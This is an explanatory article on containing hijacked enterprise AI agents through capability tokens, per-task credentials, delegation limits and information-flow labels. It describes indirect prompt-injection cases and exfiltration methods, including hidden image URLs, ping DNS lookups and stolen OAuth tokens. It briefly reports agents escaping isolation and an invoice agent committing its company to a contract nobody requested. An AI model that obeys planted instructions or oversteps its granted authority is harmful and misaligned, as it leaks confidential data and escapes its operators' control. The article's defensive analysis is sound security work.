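# Letting AI agents compute over company data without letting them release it or act on it

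## What is the difference between computing over data, disclosing it and acting on it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's requests, such as searching a document store, running code or sending a message. Companies connect agents to internal data because much office work consists of reading documents and reporting on them. But anyone who can place text where the agent will read it may be able to redirect the agent into misusing permissions that the company granted on purpose. Several families of design try to limit the damage by splitting those permissions, so that an agent can process confidential data without being able to send the results to anyone or change another system.

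Suppose a company buys parts from a dozen suppliers. A buyer in its purchasing department asks an agent to compare the suppliers' confidential contracts and email a one-page summary to a plant manager. The manager needs the conclusion but isn't allowed to read the contracts. Someone at one supplier has added white text to a white page of its contract, instructing any AI system that processes the document to send every contract in the comparison to an address outside the company. If the agent complies, the supplier learns what its rivals charge.

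### How a line in a contract becomes a command

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, the environment in which the tools run and the authority available there. A controlling program combines the buyer's request, the conversation so far, the model's earlier tool calls and their results into one text, called the context. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this arrangement as typical. The model continues the text. If it writes a tool call, the controlling program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and passes the context back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The model can reach the contract store or the mail server only by writing requests, which other software executes with whatever credentials that software holds.

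The planted line enters the model's context with the rest of the contract, in the same stream of text as the buyer's request. If the model follows the line as though the buyer had written it, this is an indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the supplier has no access to the agent and only wrote something that the agent would later read.

Security engineers tend to compare this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by fixing in advance which part is the command and which part is a value, so no value can become a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from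 all the text so far, including both the buyer's request and the supplier's white type. Developers can make attacks harder by wrapping the contract in tags or training the model to rank the user's wishes above anything in a document, but neither method creates a boundary between instructions and data.

Sources express different degrees of confidence about whether better models could close the gap. David C writes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes furthest and claims a proof that perfect prevention is impossible when a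 model maps instructions and data into one vector space and nothing outside enforces a separation. This claim covers only perfect prevention, so a model that resisted all but one attack in a million would be consistent with it and would be a great improvement. But a supplier attacking such a model through a contract could rewrite the contract many times and would need only one version to succeed.

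In a small test of this mechanism, Goel had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 work through files that contained planted instructions. The agent behaved unsafely in nine out of ten runs, and in five out of ten after Goel added a content filter. Ten runs per condition on a single model are weak evidence of how often this happens in real deployments, and newer models may do better or worse. But the agent also completed its assigned task in every run. In the contracts example, the manager would receive a good summary while the originals were sent out of the company, and nobody there would have a reason to check.

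Most of these designs therefore assume that some injection will succeed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes injection analysis, which concerns what can reach the agent, from containment, which concerns what the affected process can reach afterwards. The second depends on the process's authority.

### Three authorities in one task

Authority to compute is permission to process data, such as by reading the contracts, comparing them and drafting text about them. Authority to disclose is permission to send results to someone. Authority to act is permission to change another system. Carrying out the buyer's request uses all three, and so would following the planted line.

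| Step | Authority it needs |
|---|---|
| Fetch and read the twelve contracts | Compute |
| Compare prices and terms, draft the summary | Compute |
| Email the summary to the manager | Disclose the summary to the manager; act on the mail system |
| Planted: email the contracts to the outside address | Disclose the contracts to an outsider; act on the mail system |
| A different planted line: mark this supplier's bid as approved | Act on the purchasing system |

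Sending either of the two emails requires the same authority to act. A permission such as "this agent may send email" covers both, so allowing one and blocking the other requires a grant that names the content and the recipient. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) proposes such a grant. It treats data disclosure as its own class of action, defined by the exact data fields, recipient, channel, purpose and operation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the more general point that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised there.

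In the last row of the table, no data leaves the company, yet the harm may be worse. In their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder listed unauthorised release and unauthorised modification as separate violations, and noted that a saboteur need not see the information he changes. In their airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline may bar him from printing the passenger list, so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

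*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides authority more finely, into ten permissions that include inferring, remembering, sharing and delegating, and treats an agent's effective authority as their combination. It also distinguishes a model's output from a decision and an action. The output becomes a decision only when a planning component adopts it, and an action only when a tool call takes effect, so a system can run checks between these stages. For the contracts, the three authorities to compute, disclose and act are enough, because misusing each one causes a different kind of damage.

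Separating them also gives a better definition of a leak, because an agent can obey an injection without leaking anything. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who has authorised her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email that doesn't request a meeting contains the injection "send your calendar", and the agent complies. The agent has broken its instructions, but a genuine meeting request would have disclosed the same calendar. If the agent also has access to a private reset code and the injection makes it send that too, the code has leaked, because no legitimate request would have disclosed it. The agent may need the code for some other task, but its access never included permission to put the code in a reply. Likewise, the agent must read all of the contracts, but that doesn't determine who else may read them.

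### Actions that disclose on the side

Sending email is an obvious way to disclose data. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a study of delegation among agents in companies, also lists messaging and web posting as ways data can leave. Other tools disclose data even though their names suggest that they only read it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses two real cases. In the SpAIware attack, an instruction planted in a web page or document was saved in the "Memories" feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS, and the app then kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker's server. It sent them by displaying an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data, because fetching an image transmits its address. In the other case, a malicious prompt in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from a configuration file and then run `ping`, a harmless-looking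 command that tests whether another machine responds. `ping` must look up a machine's name before contacting it, and the name contained the keys. Many commands that could send data to unknown domains required human approval, but `ping` did not.

The purchasing agent might reasonably have a tool that looks up exchange rates or a supplier's credit rating. Each lookup sends out a query, which can disclose a price. Writing data to a shared page also discloses it to everyone who can open the page. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a finance chief's agent that is authorised to retrieve executive pay but posts it in a channel read by junior analysts, who are not authorised to see it.

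A company therefore cannot control disclosure by monitoring the mail tool alone. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) introduces GAAP, an execution environment that intercepts every request to an external service, tracks which private data the request might reveal, and blocks disclosures the user has not permitted. It asks the user about new disclosures and remembers the answers.

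### What the attacker controls

So far the supplier has controlled only a line of text. The agent is hijacked, meaning that the model follows the attacker's instructions while the software around it still works as built. Designers would be wise to assume that this one line can achieve a lot. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, assumes that the attacker determines every action the agent proposes, with all its parameters, and can replay permissions the agent obtained earlier. The agent may have authenticated itself correctly throughout, because authentication identifies the process making the call but not whose intentions it serves. KedgeFlow also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the gateway that checks the proposals, the broker that holds the credentials or the store that records the grants.

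The retrieval pipeline is the software that indexes company documents and picks out passages for the model. An attacker who controls it can give the agent contracts that the buyer isn't allowed to see, alter their text, or insert lines into documents that no outsider has written or edited. The attacker can also copy documents out directly, using the pipeline's credentials and network connection. *Bounded Agents* distinguishes this kind of attacker, who fully compromises a component such as a tool server, from one who only injects content.

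An attacker who compromises the model server controls the machine the model runs on. The attacker can read everything in the context, including all twelve contracts, and can write the model's replies directly, without needing a planted line. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that designers treat the model as an untrusted component and make no assumptions about its behaviour. This protects against forged replies, since a check on tool calls will refuse a forbidden email whoever wrote it, but it doesn't protect the copy of the contracts in the server's memory.

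A hijacked agent has to send data out through tools that someone else guards. The pipeline and the model server may be able to send it by other routes, and a check on the agent's email doesn't cover that traffic. A design can therefore protect very well against text planted to hijack the agent but provide no protection against a compromised server.

Agents can also cause harm without an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check at the point of action applies in the same way wherever a bad request comes from.

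### Four older ideas

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on his own data. Ordinary protection keeps the service from accessing anything the customer has not granted it, but doesn't stop it from passing the granted data to its owner. Lampson observed that, unlike a wrong answer, such a leak generally gives the customer no sign that it happened. The service could write the data to a file in the owner's directory, send a message to the owner's process, encode a few bits in the bill, or vary the load on the machine, which another program can measure. Total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, would prevent all these leaks, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. He proposed a more workable rule that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too,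 which for an agent would cover every tool it calls. The manager's summary resembles Lampson's bill because it has to be sent out and its form limits how much hidden data it can carry.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege, every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They presented it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. In the example, the agent would get twelve contracts instead of the whole document store, and only for as long as the comparison takes. This is worth doing, but it doesn't stop the agent from disclosing those contracts to the supplier, who wants the same twelve that the comparison needs. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised this limit and described a further level of protection, "putting strings on information", which would keep some control over data after its release to an authorised user. A tax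 adviser, for instance, must see a client's income but must not pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. In 1975, few computer systems could enforce such restrictions, and their mechanisms were incomplete.

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave those strings a mathematical form a year later. She pointed out that access controls govern immediate access to an object but not where the information can go next. In her model, every piece of data belongs to a security class, and a result takes on the restrictions of everything that went into it, so a text drawing on medical and financial records may flow only to places that can hold both. The summary of the contracts would inherit the restrictions of the contracts. Strictly applied, the rule bars the manager from receiving it until somebody deliberately decides to release it. Denning also separated explicit flows from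 implicit ones. If `b` starts at a nonzero value and the program runs `if a = 0 then b := 0`, anyone who later finds `b` unchanged learns that `a` was not zero, although nothing was copied. Similarly, if an agent emails the manager only when a price exceeds some limit, the absence of an email discloses that the price has not exceeded it.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its staff had given the compiler a licence to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost. Hardy could find no fault in the compiler's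 code. The compiler held authority from both the user and the licence, but had no way to specify which it was using for each file. An agent with a planted instruction in its context is in the same position, because it can use the company's permission to send data to an address that came from the supplier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) classes indirect injection as confused-deputy escalation, in which the attacker initiates an action that is carried out with the user's authority.

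### Access lists and capabilities

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable ticket that proves the holder's right to the object named on it. The usual alternative is to store an access-control list with each resource, recording who may use it and how.

With a list, the company's mail gateway has an entry that allows the purchasing agent to send. When the agent supplies a recipient's address, the gateway finds the agent's entry and delivers the message, regardless of whether the address came from the buyer or from white type in a contract. With capabilities, the software that launches the agent first reads the buyer's request and issues a token that stands for "send a message to this manager". The token has no field for a recipient, and nothing the model writes can turn the outside address into a token.

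Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "no designation without authority", meaning that a program cannot even name a resource it has no right to use. The paper argues that access lists and capabilities differ in how permissions are created and changed, contrary to a common belief that the two schemes are equivalent. Both can represent the same table of who may do what, since an access list stores a column of it and a set of capabilities stores a row, but that table is only a snapshot. In practice, access lists name accounts, which many processes share, whereas a capability can belong to a single running instance of a program. The token for today's comparison therefore need not work for tomorrow's. The launching software can also make the token revocable by handing out a forwarder that passes messages on, and later cutting the link. In *On access control,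 capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk have since proved in a formal setting that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

Tokens solve less for an agent than they did for the compiler. The manager's token restricts who receives the message but not what it contains, so a hijacked agent can still paste twelve full contracts into an email to a manager who isn't permitted to read them. The agent can also confuse one token with another. If the task includes sending each supplier an acknowledgement, the agent legitimately holds a token for writing to the supplier that planted the line, and the model chooses what to put in that message. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code, and its programmers knew which authority they meant to use for which file, so giving them a way to express that solved the problem. In an agent, the model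 makes the choice again on each run, after reading the attacker's text. David C draws the same contrast when he calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

### Who may decide on a release

If the model cannot safely decide whether to release data, that decision must lie with a component that the attacker's text cannot steer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a policy that an authorised user, administrator or developer sets and that external content cannot widen. A monitor outside the model enforces the policy on every action before it takes effect.

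Keeping all outside text away from the decision would be too crude, because some of it helps the agent do what it is already permitted to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts two pieces of text that could affect who gets a message. The first is an entry in a trusted directory that identifies Alice as the partner contact whom the user's grant already permits, so using it helps to carry out that permission. The second is a request in a retrieved document to copy in Bob, which would enlarge the permission. A company can also authorise in advance some ways for outside text to change what the agent does, for instance by letting it take instructions from a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions.

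The same paper warns about a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". If the source is a model that has read the supplier's contract, the supplier can influence the answer, which decides whether the draft is released. Restricting the answer to one word makes it very hard for an attacker to pass a contract through it, but doesn't prevent that influence.

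Two difficulties remain. The first is that people state tasks in ordinary language, and a person or a program has to translate "send the manager a summary" into a rule that software can enforce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this an open research problem and concedes that enforcing a policy faithfully does not show that the policy matches what the user meant. The second is human approval, because the person at a confirmation prompt is outside the model but may know only what the hijacked model has written about the email. In that case, the supplier's text can steer the person too.

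## How far can a hijacked agent reach, and how is that reach cut down?

The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on its reach, meaning the data, systems and destinations it has permission to access. Companies usually fix that reach when they set the agent up. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes the typical arrangement as a fixed set of tools and credentials that covers whatever the agent's role might need. The agent holds the whole set during every task, so an agent summarising internal documentation can still send requests to any website.

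An agent often runs with the user's own credentials. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a paper on Google's plans for access control, calls this "ambient authority" and adds that users often hold more permissions than they need. Permissions also grow over time. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds a write permission. That permission is usually wider than intended, and nobody narrows it afterward.

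### What testers and intruders found

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months in which the company's AI Red Team, staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses, assessed agents ranging from coding tools to always-on assistants. The exploitable ones tended to share four failures:

- The agent had no access control of its own.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
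- Nothing restricted its outbound network connections.
- It could read passwords and keys in plain text.

The first was the most common. Several agents each held an individual employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network, so any colleague could use that employee's permissions by asking the agent.

The failures made each other worse. The testers often claimed to be "debugging" or to be administrators, and the agents then regularly did as they asked. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine. With that kind of control, one ordinary command prints every credential stored in the program's settings. Where network rules stopped the testers from sending credentials out directly, they could often persuade the agent to type the credentials into the chat window. These findings cover only the agents that one company's team assessed, so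 they don't show how common the mistakes are elsewhere.

A copied credential is worse than a hijacked agent in one respect, because the thief can use it from another machine, where none of the agent's own controls apply. This happened on a large scale in August 2025 to customers of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Drift connected to its customers' other systems through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application access to another without sharing a password. The application receives a token, and anyone who presents that token gets the access.

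*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, reports that intruders used Drift's tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. They queried companies' databases at Salesforce, a customer-records service, exported large volumes of data, and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. According to CPO Magazine, Salesforce said the theft had affected only a "small number of customers". Google's figure counts organisations that may have lost data, so it could be much higher than the number that did.

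Narrower tokens would have helped in two ways. First, they could have expired sooner. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, the intruders were inside Salesloft's development platform between March and June. If they took the tokens then, a token valid for ten minutes would have been useless by August. But The Hacker News reports that they also took refresh tokens, which an application exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Short-lived access tokens would have helped little unless the refresh tokens had also expired or had required a key that the thieves lacked.

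The second concerns scope. The intruders also obtained tokens for Drift's email integration, but these gave access only to mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift. Larsen and colleagues write that no other account in the same company was within reach. The Salesforce tokens, by contrast, let the intruders query users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases in bulk. A token limited to the records of the customer then chatting with Drift would have returned a few records at a time.

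Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports a more recent theft that went further. Intruders broke into Context.ai, which makes an AI office suite, and probably took the OAuth tokens of some of its users. They used one of these to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a hosting company where an employee used the tool. They took over the employee's account, moved into Vercel's internal systems and obtained some customers' Vercel credentials. Vercel said the compromise of the tool might affect hundreds of users in many organisations. Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (November 2026) reported that hackers were also stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running models on a victim's account.

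### Three measures of exposure

OpenAI's August 2026 guide distinguishes three quantities that help a company compare agents. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can access, do and send to, which is what "reach" means here. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the company's controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can cause before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

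Suppose the purchasing agent can read every document the buyer can read and can email anyone. If the company's network blocks mail to outside addresses, the reachable surface still includes all those documents, but the effective blast radius shrinks because the planted line can no longer get the agent to email them to the supplier. If a person must also approve every message, the agent can only draft emails on its own. OpenAI warns against relying too much on that approval, because it doesn't undo the sensitive read or cover other permitted paths by which the data could leave, such as a lookup on an outside website.

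Cutting the documents from thousands to twelve directly reduces the first quantity and limits the damage if a later control fails. Telling the agent to ignore suspicious text does not enforce a limit on any of the three.

### A credential for one task

A company can narrow an agent's reach by giving it a fresh, limited credential for each task, as OpenAI and Microsoft both recommend. The most detailed version is in Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a reference architecture from the network company Cloudflare. For the buyer's request, it would work roughly as follows.

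The agent first needs an identity separate from the buyer's account. Without one, the mail server's log records only that the buyer sent a message, and an investigator can't tell whether a person or a hijacked agent sent it. The company also can't suspend the agent without locking the buyer out. Microsoft advises keeping this identity stable, with a named owner and a stated purpose, and putting time limits on the agent's permissions rather than on the identity.

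When the buyer submits the request, the company's software creates a task token. OpenAI describes this token as tied to the person who started the task and to the running copy of the agent. It records what the task is for and what it may touch. In Silverlock's design, those limits come from a template that somebody writes once for each kind of task, such as "compare the contracts for one part and email a summary to one manager", so the number of policies depends on how many kinds of task the company has, not on how often they run. The software fixes the limits before the agent starts, and the agent can ask for narrower limits but never wider ones. The supplier's white text can't widen them because the agent reads it only after they are set.

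To open the contract store, the controlling program must exchange the task token for a short-lived credential. Each credential works for one resource and one kind of operation, so the program gets one to read the contracts and another later to send a message. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a published standard, defines how to request the exchange and how to record who is acting for whom. The standard permits a narrower token but doesn't require one, because what the server issues depends on its policy.

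A second standard, DPoP, guards against theft of the credential by tying it to a cryptographic key held by the controlling program. The program must prove that it has the key each time it makes a request. A thief who copies the credential from a log can't use it without the key, and the model never receives the key. But the proof covers only the type of request and the web address it goes to, not the body, where an email's recipient and text would usually be. Silverlock therefore has the software freeze the complete request, check it, and send exactly what it checked.

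Tying the credential to a key doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the agent's requests pass through the controlling program, which holds the key and will prove possession for bad requests as well as good ones. Only limits on what the credential permits can stop the bad requests. Microsoft advises having the document store and the mail server check these limits again at every call, since a service that relies on an earlier check becomes the weakest point in the system.

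The credential should expire when the task ends. If something goes wrong sooner, stopping the agent and revoking its authority are separate steps, as OpenAI notes. A stopped agent may leave behind a token that another service still accepts, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way. Revocation can also come too late. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August 2025, but the intruders had already exported records that could contain passwords and keys. Larsen and colleagues told customers to search their data for such secrets and replace every one they found.

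### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. The purchasing agent might start twelve sub-agents, each extracting the prices from one contract. A token exchange can record this chain of delegation, but *Bounded Agents* observes that recording the chain doesn't reduce the authority passed along it. The paper proposes that software outside the model calculate a smaller grant at each step.

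A grant, or scope, has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the pairs of actions it must not combine (X). When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the first agent's scope with the scope that belongs to the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The first three parts keep only what both scopes allow, and the fourth keeps every prohibition from either. If the purchasing agent may read twelve contracts and send one email, but the sub-agent's role covers only reading one of those contracts, the sub-agent can read that contract but cannot send anything.

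The chain also carries a budget that limits, among other things, the depth of delegation, the number of irreversible actions and the total blast radius. To measure blast radius, the company gives each resource a score between 0 and 1. A sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used, so an agent can't reset the count by starting a new helper. *Bounded Agents* uses these rules to prove that a sub-agent can never reach more than its parent. An agent can reach only the resources that are in scope and fit the remaining budget. Neither the scope nor the remaining budget can grow from one step to the next, so the set of reachable resources can't grow either.

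However, the proof allows the set to stay the same size. If a company gives every sub-agent a broad role, it adds components that can be attacked without reducing how far a hijacked agent can reach.

Delegation helps the buyer when each sub-agent has a narrow role. The planted instruction at first reaches only the sub-agent that reads the supplier's own contract, and that sub-agent has only information the supplier already knows. But the sub-agent has to report back, and if its answer includes the planted instruction, the instruction reaches the main agent, which has the other suppliers' prices and permission to send mail.

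### Why all three permissions must agree

Silverlock calculates a task's effective permission as U ∩ G ∩ T, where U is what the user may do, G is what the agent's own identity may do and T is what the task template allows. Each set can exclude actions that the other two allow. The data owners' rules can reduce the permission further.

If the user's permissions don't limit access, anyone who can talk to the agent gets whatever the agent and the template allow. NVIDIA's testers found something close to this on internal networks. A junior employee could ask for a comparison of contracts they aren't allowed to read. If the agent has no limits of its own, a purchasing agent working for a finance director could open payroll files whenever a template was too loose.

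The usual mistake is to set permissions without considering the task. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount are within the payment system's limits, but renewal commits the company to a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to sign. The user and the agent may both have permission to make such a payment, and only the definition of the task rules it out.

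Suppose the buyer can open 18,000 company documents and the agent's identity can open 2,400 supplier contracts. The task template names the folder for this part, which holds 15 documents. Three of them are drafts that only the legal department may open, so the buyer's permissions exclude them, leaving 12 documents in the overlap.

| Invented example | Agent using the buyer's standing credential | Agent with a credential for this task | Sub-agent reading one contract |
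|---|---|---|---|
| Documents it can read | 18,000 | 12 | 1 |
| People it can email | Anyone | The plant manager | Nobody |
| Purchasing records it can change | All those the buyer can change | None | None |
| How long access lasts | Until someone revokes it | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

In this example, the number of documents within reach falls by a factor of 1,500. A thief looking for anything valuable would lose access to almost all of them, and the planted instruction to email an outside address would fail. But the 12 contracts still within reach include all the ones the supplier wanted.

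The calculation assumes a single user. An agent that serves a team channel acts for several people with different permissions, and Silverlock doesn't claim to solve that case. Limiting the agent to what everyone in the channel may see would make it safer but much less useful. Even then, the agent could store an answer it worked out under one person's permissions and later give it to someone who lacks them.

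### Who decides what the task needs

All of this depends on someone defining the task correctly. Templates are predictable, but a person has to write each one, and they suit routine work best. Noyan proposes a classifier, a separate model that reads the user's request before the agent starts and predicts which of 15 permissions the task requires. It grants risky permissions, such as sending external email, only when its confidence is high. The agent takes no part in the decision. Each department has a fixed limit on the permissions that can be granted, and a further rule removes dangerous combinations.

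Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can influence the wording of the request could get the classifier to grant any permission within the department's limit, except the forbidden combinations. Open-ended work causes a different problem. An engineer's agent may start by reading a ticket about a fault and only then find that it needs to inspect and run the source code. A classifier that saw only the original request must either withhold those permissions, which stops the work, or grant them in advance to every task of that kind.

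Valente and Zalewski would decide whether to allow each action at the moment the agent attempts it. Fixed rules set a minimum, and an AI "reasoning engine" then considers the user's job, current assignments and recent behaviour. In their example, a sales agent tries to open a confidential strategy document for an employee who handles financial-services accounts in one region. The system requires the employee to confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the document. This approach could accommodate the engineer's widening search better than a fixed list.

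Silverlock advises more caution about basing access on inferred intentions, because an attacker can shape the inference through the same text that misleads the agent. The Cloudflare design allows inferred intentions to inform a judgement of risk but never to raise the task's ceiling. It adjusts templates over time by logging which permissions went unused and which refusals coincided with failed work. A person reviews each proposed change, which applies only to later tasks. Silverlock adds that repeated refusals prove little by themselves, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

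Silverlock's caution seems right for a hijacked agent, because the reasoning engine's strength is that it considers more context, and some of that context comes from the agent.

### How the proposals were tested

None of these proposals reports results from a working company. Silverlock and *Beyond Zero* describe designs and give worked examples, but don't measure security or lost work. Noyan and *Bounded Agents* report tests, all on synthetic data.

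Noyan had a language model write 600 requests that employees of a fictional software company might make. A separate call to a model then labelled each request with the permissions it needed. One reviewer independently labelled a sample of 60, and the two sets of labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.917 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The reviewer then re-examined the disagreements alongside the model's reasons and decided the model was right in half of them. Measured against the corrected labels, the model chose exactly the right set of permissions for 85% of the requests. Its errors were mostly on the safe side, as it wrongly withheld permissions at a rate of 4.4% and wrongly granted them at a rate of 0.2%.

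These figures describe only the labels. Noyan has not yet trained the classifier that would learn from them or tested the complete system against an attack. The exercise did show that limits are hard to write in advance. In the first batch, 46 requests needed a permission that the employee's department didn't have, and most of them looked like reasonable work. Noyan cut the number to 3 by clarifying the company's policy and, in several departments, widening the limits. Real companies would probably face the same pressure to widen limits, and doing so restores some of the reach that the scheme is meant to remove.

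The main experiment in *Bounded Agents* tested enforcement on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call, as if the model had obeyed the attacker. Attempts to send data out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the defence, depending on the type of task, and in none with it. The success rate of deletions and similar destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of unauthorised changes from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still worked used the same type of action as the user's real task, such as creating a calendar event.

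The protection against data theft came entirely from the list of forbidden pairs and depended on that list being complete. In a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the scheme blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When the experimenter removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded 60.4% of the time even with the full list.

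The defence also lowered the task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points across 949 pairings of a user task with an attack, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions that required approval. The checks took well under a millisecond. The paper's author also designed 24 further attack variants with full knowledge of the defence, and one got through. It read the data in one session and sent it in another, which works because the scheme keeps no record of past actions after a session ends. Outside attackers might find other attacks that work.

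### A permitted read, then a permitted send

Narrow credentials restrict each action separately, but a leak may combine two actions that are each allowed. OpenAI advises companies to review permissions in combination, because an agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages outside the company could disclose that data.

The proposals make an agent's permission to communicate externally depend on its access to confidential data. *Bounded Agents* blocks external messages once the agent has read confidential data. Noyan's rule removes external email and web requests from any task that can read the database. When an agent requests protected data under Silverlock's "Trust Ratchet", the software closes the outside connections before it lets the model see the data, and keeps them closed for the rest of the task.

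All three would stop the supplier's line from sending contracts to an outside address, but they could also block legitimate jobs. Noyan notes that many such jobs read a database and then call another internal system over the web, and a rule that can't tell internal addresses from external ones would break them.

The buyer's task is harder still, because the agent must read confidential contracts and then send a message based on them. A rule against that combination would block the summary. *Bounded Agents* lets the declared task override a forbidden pair of actions when the task explicitly calls for both, as the buyer's does. The agent may then read the twelve contracts and email the plant manager. Its credential, like the capability token for messaging the manager, determines who receives the email but not what the email contains.

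## How can labels on data stop a hijacked agent from leaking it?

Labels on data can restrict what the purchasing agent puts in its message. Under information-flow control, every piece of data has a label recording who may read it and who may have influenced it. Software outside the model copies these labels onto everything the agent derives from the data, and checks them before a message leaves or a change takes effect. The check doesn't have to recognise an attack or understand the message, so the wording of the planted line doesn't affect it.

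*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies this idea to ordinary tool-calling agents.

### How labels combine

A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. Suppose, in an example from Costa and colleagues, that A, B and C may read one document and that B, C and D may read another. Anything the agent derives from both may go only to people on both lists:

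{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The symbol ⊔, called "join", stands for combining two labels. If the agent then tries to message D, the software blocks the message, even though D is allowed to read one of the documents. It would do so even if the message quoted only that document, because it tracks only which documents went into a text.

An integrity label can list everyone who may have written a piece of data. When data from several sources is combined, the result's label is the union of their lists. If A, B and C can edit one document and B, C and D can edit another, all four may have contributed to a text that draws on both. A simpler scheme has only two integrity values, trusted and untrusted, and any mixture of the two is untrusted.

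A new source can therefore shorten the list of readers and lengthen the list of possible writers, but never the reverse. Labels with such an order and join form a lattice, the structure Denning introduced in 1976. The order, written ⊑, means "may flow to". If each property has two values, trusted public data is at the bottom and may flow anywhere, while untrusted secret data is at the top. Data moves down only when someone deliberately relabels it.

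Suppose the buyer and two colleagues, Ben and Carla, may read eleven of the contracts, but only the buyer and Ben may read the twelfth. The plant manager may not read any of them. A comparison of all twelve may then go only to the buyer and Ben. The comparison is also untrusted, because suppliers wrote part of what went into it.

### Two rules at the tool call

In the labelled version of the agent's loop, each tool attaches labels to the data it returns. One label can cover a whole result, or each field can have its own, so an email can have a trusted timestamp and an untrusted body. The user's request normally starts out trusted and public. When the model replies, the software labels the reply with the join of all the labels in the context. It takes this cautious approach because it has no general way to tell which parts of the context affected the reply. Costa and colleagues mention newer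 methods that try to find the messages that affected the reply and regenerate it from those alone, but FIDES doesn't use these methods.

The software then checks each tool call against two rules. The trusted-context rule covers consequential calls, such as sending a message or changing a record. In its strict form, it allows the call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments came from trusted data. The reader rule allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data.

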